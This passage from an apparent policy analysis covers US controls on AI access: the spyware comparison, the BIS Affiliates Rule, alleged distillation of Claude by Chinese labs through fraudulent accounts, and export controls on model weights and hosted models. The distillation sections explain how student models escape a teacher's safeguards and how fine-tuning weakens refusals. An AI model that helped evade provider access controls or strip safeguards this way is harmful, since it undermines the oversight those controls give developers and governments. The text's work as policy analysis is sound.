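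The Atlantic Council argued later in July that governments had already faced this problem with spyware, software for secretly monitoring phones and computers. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which members coordinate export controls on arms and technology with military uses. Some states never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. When one country tightened its rules, spyware companies set up elsewhere.

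The Council's evidence comes from its Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. The project found that companies systematically created foreign subsidiaries to escape restrictions, a practice it calls jurisdiction hopping. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales. Investors also moved money across borders in ways that made the real owners hard to trace.

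A rule that lists particular companies and countries is easy to avoid in such a market, because registering a new company is quicker than amending the list. The Council therefore recommends that governments regulate the whole chain. AI resellers and business customers would have to disclose their real owners. Regulators would track the officers and controlling owners of restricted companies when they moved to new firms, and American screening of investment abroad would cover offensive AI capabilities. The Council also wants allied countries to take part, because rules that bind only three American developers don't cover other suppliers.

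The comparison correctly shows how easily companies can hide behind subsidiaries, but QuaDream was a seller escaping its home government's controls, whereas in Singapore the buyers had the foreign subsidiaries and the sellers were still American. The US government could forbid these sales by OpenAI and Google without Singapore's help, but had not done so. Developers of the strongest models would also find it harder to relocate than a small spyware firm would, because they depend on data centres and staff.

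The comparison with spyware vendors fits resellers better. An unauthorised service that sells Claude access through a messaging app can close and reopen under a new name, as a spyware vendor can. Requiring AWS or Anthropic to identify only their direct customers would miss such a service, because the account it uses belongs to somebody else. Requiring legitimate resellers to identify their buyers would help somewhat, but people who already open accounts with false details would ignore the rule.

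AI companies also have far more customers than spyware companies, which sell mostly to governments and can investigate each buyer. Most people who pay for a language model want help with something harmless, like a spreadsheet. Extending ownership checks to all AI customers would take much more work than the spyware controls required.

### The Affiliates Rule

As a first step, the Atlantic Council suggested expanding the Affiliates Rule, an American ownership test that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025. BIS, a Commerce Department agency, runs export controls on dual-use goods and technology. It maintains an Entity List of foreign parties to which exporters can't send specified items without a licence. Previously, these restrictions didn't cover a listed party's subsidiary if it was legally separate and not itself on the list. The rule, *Expansion of End-User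 Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, extended them automatically to any entity in which listed parties own at least 50%.

National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains how to count. If *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the stakes held by listed parties or by companies the rule already covers, a foreign company is covered when

*s₁* + *s₂* + … ≥ 50%.

Two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of a joint venture therefore bring it under the rule. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C. B is covered, so its stake in C counts in full and C is covered too, even though the listed company's indirect share of C is only a quarter.

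BIS's test is based on ownership, so a firm would not be covered automatically if a listed company held 40% of its shares, even if that company could appoint most of its directors. Anthropic's rule is broader in this respect because it covers control as well as majority ownership. It also applies to owners from China generally, not only those on a list. If a Chinese and a Singaporean company each owned half of a venture, however, Anthropic's threshold of "more than 50%" would not be met, and the result would depend on who controlled the venture. BIS's test would cover the venture if the Chinese company was listed.

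The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. BIS (2025) set the suspension of the rule to end on 9 November 2026. On that day, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027, when the two governments' extended trade truce was also due to end.

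In December 2026 the rule is still suspended, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again. National Law Review expects it to remain a bargaining tool in trade talks, which makes its future hard to predict. Because Washington may exchange it for mineral supplies, the rule is a poor basis for a long-term access policy, however well it defines ownership.

Even if the rule had been in force in July, it probably would not have stopped the Singapore sales. It covers subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, of certain military end users and of some parties under sanctions. The 1260H list isn't among them, so a Chinese parent's presence on that list would not bring its subsidiaries under the rule. The rule also applies only to exports of items that BIS controls. A customer who sends questions to an American server and receives answers may not be getting any such item. To cover the Singapore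 sales, the government would have to choose which parent companies matter and make access to a hosted model something that requires a licence. (BIS took up the related matter of rented computing power in November, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reports.)

### What the checks cost ordinary customers

The Affiliates Rule gives some indication of how difficult ownership checks can be. The law firm Fenwick noted that it caused difficulties for businesses that couldn't readily find out who owned their customers. The government's public screening list doesn't name the affiliates, so exporters have to identify them themselves. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it has to resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or confirm that an exception applies before shipping.

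BIS's paperwork estimates look small by comparison. Thomson Reuters reports that the agency expected the year-long suspension to eliminate the need for about 245 licence applications, which at BIS's estimate of 29.7 minutes each comes to about 120 hours nationwide. That total excludes the time companies spend investigating customers who turn out not to need a licence, which is probably most of the work.

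For AI services, part of that burden would fall on customers who have done nothing wrong. A startup partly owned by investment funds may have no right to know who invested in them. A freelance programmer has no owners to disclose but may have to submit identity documents, and can lose days of work if an automated check rejects them. Someone who has moved abroad may still have a tax address in an unsupported country. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort out such problems, but a small customer may just choose another model.

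Every extra check makes a downloadable model, which requires no account, look more convenient, and that model could be Chinese. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that experts blamed Washington's improvised decisions about access for hurting its own effort to spread American AI abroad, while cheap Chinese models became harder to ignore. A stable ownership rule would still add checks, but it might do less harm than repeated policy changes, since customers could at least plan around it.

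A provider could reduce the burden by investigating only customers who spend a lot or want the most dangerous capabilities. That would spare freelance programmers and still catch a large subsidiary buying under its own name. A buyer that wanted to stay hidden could split its purchases among many small accounts.

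## 2023–2026: training on another model's answers

A customer with API access can save the answers of one model, the teacher, and use them to train another, the student. This is called distillation. In 2026, Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through tens of thousands of fake accounts.

### From prompts to a student

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing broken programs. It writes thousands of prompts, each with a broken program and a request to fix it, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It runs the repaired programs and discards the answers that fail, along with duplicates and refusals. It then trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

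How much the student learns from each answer depends on how much of the teacher's output the company can see. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from all these probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), the loss at that step is

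*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training reduces this loss, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Both models calculate their probabilities from raw scores *z*, using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z*(*u*)/*T*), summed over all tokens *u*.

Raising *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so the student learns more from the tokens to which the teacher gave lower probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Perth.

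Customers of a hosted model normally see only the text. The student then has to treat each token the teacher wrote as the correct one. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), summed from *t* = 1 to *n*.

In the example, the student learns to write "Canberra" but learns nothing about Sydney. This is ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by a model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the classic method isn't possible with hosted models because they don't give users the information it needs. He prefers to call the text-only version "synthetic data".

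### Alpaca

In March 2023, a Stanford team used the text-only method to train a model called Alpaca for less than $600. The team gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, 175 human-written tasks and had it write and answer more in the same style. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. The team then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, on those examples, which took three hours on eight high-end chips and cost less than $100. It withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta.

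Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The comparison was small, and LLaMA had already learned language and facts during Meta's far more expensive pre-training, so the result doesn't show that $600 was enough to match an OpenAI model. Alpaca's training mostly taught it to present what LLaMA had learned as helpful answers.

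The team limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. The team also considered Alpaca's safety measures inadequate for general use, and added OpenAI's content filter to the public demonstration. Anyone who repeated the training with the published data would get a similar model without the filter.

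### What the student doesn't inherit

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers does not inherit the teacher's filters and monitoring, which run on its provider's servers. The student would learn to refuse if it were trained on many of the teacher's refusals, but a company collecting solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and has no use for them. Training on even harmless answers can weaken a model's existing refusals, as the Alpaca data did to Llama 2 in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

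The teacher's refusals still give some protection. If Claude declines to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the distiller has no answer to train on, and the student would have to learn the method from its own pre-training or another source. Refusals give less protection against hacking, because a student that learns to find and repair software flaws also learns much of what an attacker needs.

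The teacher's test results don't apply to the student either. Anthropic tests a particular set of weights, and the student has different weights and usually a different size and pre-training. It may be weaker than Claude in one field and stronger in another. Students can even surpass their teachers. In Interconnects, Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. The teacher's safety results therefore don't set an upper limit on what the student can do.

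The student is also legally a new model, because the distiller never had the teacher's weights to modify. The EU's one-third rule for modified models therefore doesn't make it a modification of the teacher, though a student built on somebody else's open weights, as Alpaca was on LLaMA, could be a modification of that other model. If a company offers its student in Europe, its duties as a provider depend on the computing used in the student's own training. Elsewhere, testing depends on the company's promises and local law.

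### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests targeted |
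|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers as well as to produce answers to copy. Those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, since a student model can learn more from the steps of a solution than from the result.

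Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network and account data and, in some cases, observations from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext (2026). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic also asked Congress to restrict China's access to American computing power and to clarify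 antitrust law so that AI companies could share information about such attacks, according to RANE (2026).

Kevin Xu had argued in Interconnected that independent laboratories such as Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside big technology groups can use data from the rest of the business. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba weakens this theory, because Alibaba is one of the largest of those groups. If Anthropic is right, either Alibaba's own data was not enough or Claude's answers were cheaper.

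All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. It published totals and descriptions but no account records that outsiders could check, and it used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that OpenAI told a House committee DeepSeek had collected its models' output, and that Google reported attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini. These reports make it more likely that large-scale collection took place, but they also come from companies with a commercial interest. Even accurate counts of exchanges wouldn't show how much of the text the Chinese companies used for training.

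Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the Chinese government had called the American companies' earlier complaints baseless. It gave a fuller reply after the Kimi K3 dispute in July.

Anthropic responded to the campaigns by building software to recognise patterns of requests typical of distillation, sharing technical information with other developers and cloud companies, and tightening identity checks for educational, security research and startup accounts. It was also developing changes to its products and models that would make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers. This is difficult because clear, step-by-step explanations are useful both to customers and for training other models.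 Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

### How much computing would it take?

Anthropic didn't say how long the exchanges were or how large the student models were. The following example therefore rests on illustrative assumptions: that each of 16 million exchanges contains 2,000 tokens, and that the student has 32 billion active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for each token. (Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time.) The exchanges then contain

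16,000,000 × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10^10 tokens.

At six operations per active parameter for each token, training on them once takes

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is less than a thousandth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Even with longer exchanges and a larger student, training takes far less than 10^25 FLOP. Lambert's estimate in Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Training a model of that size on 400 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of 10^25.

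The answers would probably cost more than the training. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so 3.2 × 10^10 tokens would cost $1.6 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the training run in the first example would cost about $11,000.

Pre-training the student model may take far more computing than training it on a teacher's answers, and could bring it above a legal threshold. But a regulator couldn't tell from the total how much the student had learned from the teacher. Records of who bought the answers would be more useful for finding distillation.

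### Was Kimi K3 distilled from Claude Fable?

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored it 57.1 on its index of general ability. codepointer notes that this was close behind Claude Fable 5 (59.9) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (55.7). On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable, on an industrial scale. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a heist.

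Kratsios cited information held by the US government. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless and complained about the lack of evidence. They also pointed out that a model's output isn't protected by copyright.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The interval was longer than his dates suggest, because Fable had reached Amazon cloud customers in June. Moonshot also wouldn't have needed to train all of K3 after Fable appeared, because developers can add another model's answers late in training.

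Even so, a few weeks is very little time. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that a developer mainly uses a teacher's answers at the start of post-training, to introduce a new way of reasoning. More rounds of data selection and a great deal of reinforcement learning follow. Given that schedule, he thinks Fable, as a teacher, probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

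There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. Soon after the launch, users shared a screenshot in which K3 said it was Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 did this in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. Researchers had already used contradictions in a model's stated identity as a sign of distillation, for example in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* by Lee, Zhou and colleagues. Lambert also attributes such slips to training on another model's text.

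A mistaken name is still weak evidence of how much K3 learned from Claude. A model could pick up the name from the many Claude conversations on the internet, without anyone collecting answers on purpose. The name also doesn't show which version of Claude was involved. But together with the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February, it makes some use of earlier Claude models likely. Kratsios's narrower claim about Fable remains unproven and, given the dates, looks doubtful as an explanation of K3's strength. He also said that Moonshot had bought restricted Nvidia servers and used similar chips in Thailand. If so, extra computing power could explain some of K3's progress.

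China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026, English translation) said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and pointed to the short interval between the releases. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American developer, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

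### How much capability passes to the student

The Kimi dispute is part of a wider disagreement about whether distillation explains China's progress in AI. American officials and companies say it explains a lot. Anthropic wrote in February that the apparently rapid advances of the three accused laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI, citing Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026.

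Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues instead that the teacher's answers mainly give the student a quick start. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models itself. In Beren's account, the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, and text from another model can even hinder it. DeepSeek had shown in 2025 that a developer could skip the quick start, by training one version of its R1 model with reinforcement learning alone. This worked, though less efficiently.

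Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write solutions, as American developers do, but that they distil instead because it is cheaper and easier. If he is right, cutting off access to Claude would raise their costs without stopping them.

A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing problems or grading the student model's attempts. Anthropic says the accused companies used Claude for both. Lambert doubts this had much effect because the grading requests were few, grading by a model is unreliable, and a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use throughout a large training run.

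Lambert says developers have typically used about a million prompts for the stage of post-training at which a student model learns from written answers. Of the February figures, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be many times that, Moonshot's 3.4 million would also be a large set, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would be a small one. Lambert expected DeepSeek's data to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the data from the two larger campaigns could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but would not be a crucial factor in what the companies' models could do.

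The number of answers is only a rough guide because some answers make a student model worse. Lambert describes cases in Interconnects where data from a strong teacher unexpectedly lowered a student's performance, and he has since found that the best teacher is often a smaller model. Distillation probably helps most when a developer starts work in a field where the teacher is far ahead, such as advanced physics problems. A few good solutions can then give the student enough skill to start learning from its own attempts.

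In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters found that distillation of American models had spread from university experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies had developed software to automate the process and employed specialists to prepare the training material.

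In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from the university and the food delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

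The review is good evidence that the practice is common and that its users find it useful, but weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models. The published examples involve older OpenAI models and aim to give smaller systems particular skills, and the Shanghai dataset was about a fifth the size of Alpaca's. Reuters itself noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

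A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A developer could measure the effect by training the same student model with and without the teacher model's answers, but a company accused of theft has little reason to publish the result.

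The evidence favours the sceptics' main point, that distillation doesn't supply most of what the best Chinese models can do, though it probably saves their developers money and some months of work in particular fields. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, even Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions, concede that the size of the transfer is unclear and disputed.

They also describe a danger that doesn't depend on its exact size. A distilled model with weak safeguards could lower the standard for later American releases, because Google and others compare their models with what is already available.

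### Washington's response

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. Kratsios addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He also warned that distillers could strip out security protections, as ASIS International reports. He wrote that distilled products could appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks, a narrower claim about performance than some officials made later.

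NSTM-4 imposes no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists its commitments as sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about distillation, but uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared. The article's author, whose organisation had asked for official guidance on this, thinks narrow exchanges of security information would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will restrict them until the government confirms this.

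Congress considered a stronger measure, Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The bill was introduced on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and which had supplied fraudulent accounts. The government would name the attackers on a public list and update its report to Congress every year for three years.

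Officials would then vote on whether to add those entities, and certain companies they majority-own, to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property under an emergency powers law. Just Security defends that discretion as useful in negotiations, since the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. It could also become law as part of the annual defence bill.

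The required assessment may be the most useful part of H.R. 8283, because it would examine how much each laboratory relied on distillation. So far the public has relied mostly on what the American companies disclosed about their own accounts. A government report could still be one-sided, but it would give Congress specific findings to question.

The executive branch could impose penalties without a new law. On 23 July, the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies again in September. When Reuters asked about the issue in November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's, which suggests the designations were still only a threat.

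Commerce Department officials had also raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, and made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. American developers define that boundary for their customers by contract, but it may not be defined in Chinese law.

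The case for penalties is that the American companies can close accounts but can't make distillation unprofitable. Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List first, then imposing financial sanctions if they continue distilling. A listing would make it harder for them to buy American chips and other controlled goods. It wouldn't reliably stop them from obtaining Claude's answers, because export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026) and the companies had already been accused of using false names.

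Sanctions could also hurt American businesses that build products on Chinese open-weight models. China's Ministry of Commerce cited an appeal by nearly 200 American startups to keep access to those models. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did before the Affiliates Rule was suspended.

Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on text and images from the internet, often without permission. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security responds that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic's account is correct, the fraud is a real difference, and it gives the government a stronger case than a claim that developers own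 their models' answers. It's unsettled whether a model's answers, even in bulk, can be trade secrets.

Neither NSTM-4 nor the penalties in H.R. 8283 would require anyone to test a student model. Both aim to protect the teacher model. A sanctioned developer could keep running and improving a student model it had already trained, and if it published the weights, other companies could build on them without querying Claude. Just Security cites an analysis that found other laboratories in China already adopting the extracted capabilities from open-weight releases and published designs. Sanctions on the original distiller would not easily reach those laboratories.

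## January 2025–July 2026: US export controls on weights and on access

The US government can sanction a foreign company for distilling a model only after the company has collected the model's outputs. Export controls let it require a licence before anything leaves the country. It has tried this on AI models twice. A January 2025 rule covered model weights, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted any foreigner's use of two hosted models, and their developer switched both off worldwide in response.

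### What counts as an export

BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending such an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export. A company in Malaysia that resells American servers to a firm in Thailand may need an American licence, although neither company is American. The regulations also cover some foreign products made directly with American technology or equipment (Mondaq, 2025).

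Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, it makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a Seattle firm that gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer on a work visa has exported them to Canada. An engineer with a green card isn't a foreign person under the regulations, so they could see the same designs without a licence.

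A deemed export requires a release. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item or potential access to it is not necessarily a release, because the foreigner may learn nothing about the underlying technology. The regulations' definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

BIS took a similar view of software used remotely. Someone abroad who uses an accounting program on an American server gets the results but not the program. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that such access was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On this view, a foreigner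 receives an export by downloading controlled weights but not by sending the model a prompt.

### The weight control in the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also set out the first US controls on model weights, under a new classification, 4E091. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS believed that no existing model had reached this threshold, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put at about double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time.

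BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany. Companies from those countries often would not need a licence. If they met security conditions, they could also keep the weights in data centres elsewhere, except in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The rule had several exemptions. In this example, four companies want to send weights to a company in India, which is not one of the 18 allies.

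| Company and model | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, an American company, has a private model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | The model is above 10^26 |
| B publishes the weights of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 | No | Published weights are exempt |
| A applies again after B's release | No | A's model took less computing than the best published one |
| C trains B's published model with another 5 × 10^25 and keeps the result private | Disputed | The extra training is about 11% of the new total |
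| D, in the United Arab Emirates, trains a private model with 5 × 10^26 on American chips | Yes | The chips bring the weights under US rules |

The exemption for published weights let the stronger of the two American models go anywhere, including to a military laboratory in China. BIS avoided the oddity of controlling only the weaker one by letting the threshold rise. If *P* is the computing needed to train a model as good as the best published one, the threshold was

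max(10^26, *P*).

Raising the control threshold to match the best open model made sense for each individual licence, since refusing an Indian company a closed model achieves little if the company can download a stronger open one. But it also let any publisher, including one in China, end American control over every closed model weaker than the open model it released.

Law firms disagreed about how much C could modify a published model before needing a licence. Perkins Coie gives the allowance as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever is higher, and Mondaq gives 10^25 or 10%. C would need a licence under Mondaq's figures but not under Perkins Coie's. The difference matters little for safeguards, because removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than either allowance. At the chip price in the distillation example, even 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million.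 C could also avoid the licence question by publishing its modified model.

D's model shows how far the rule reached abroad. Weights trained outside the United States fell under US jurisdiction if the developer used certain chips controlled by BIS, including most of the best ones. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) notes that the same applied to later changes such as fine-tuning and quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. A developer whose chips fell outside US jurisdiction would not have needed a licence.

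D would not have needed a licence to sell API access to the Indian company, because the weights would have stayed on D's servers. The rule therefore controlled copies of the weights but did not restrict access to hosted models through resellers and subsidiaries.

No developer had to comply with the requirements. They would have applied from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A year later, the Trump administration decided that an AI model was too dangerous for foreigners to use, but it had no general rule about models to apply.

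### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order that let AI companies voluntarily cooperate with the government on releasing advanced models. It also told federal agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, with an August deadline, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The first serious dispute came ten days after the order.

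Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of Fable's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the partners were roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. A member of the public who could defeat Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos.

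Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. BIS uses these letters to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for stated exports, and doesn't have to publish them or consult anyone first. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used the same tool to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

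Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. To keep serving all its users, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign user of either model.

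Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Some reports claimed that Fable had returned around 18 June with nationality checks, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew that claim because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

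In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable remained under export control. He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress with the government and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

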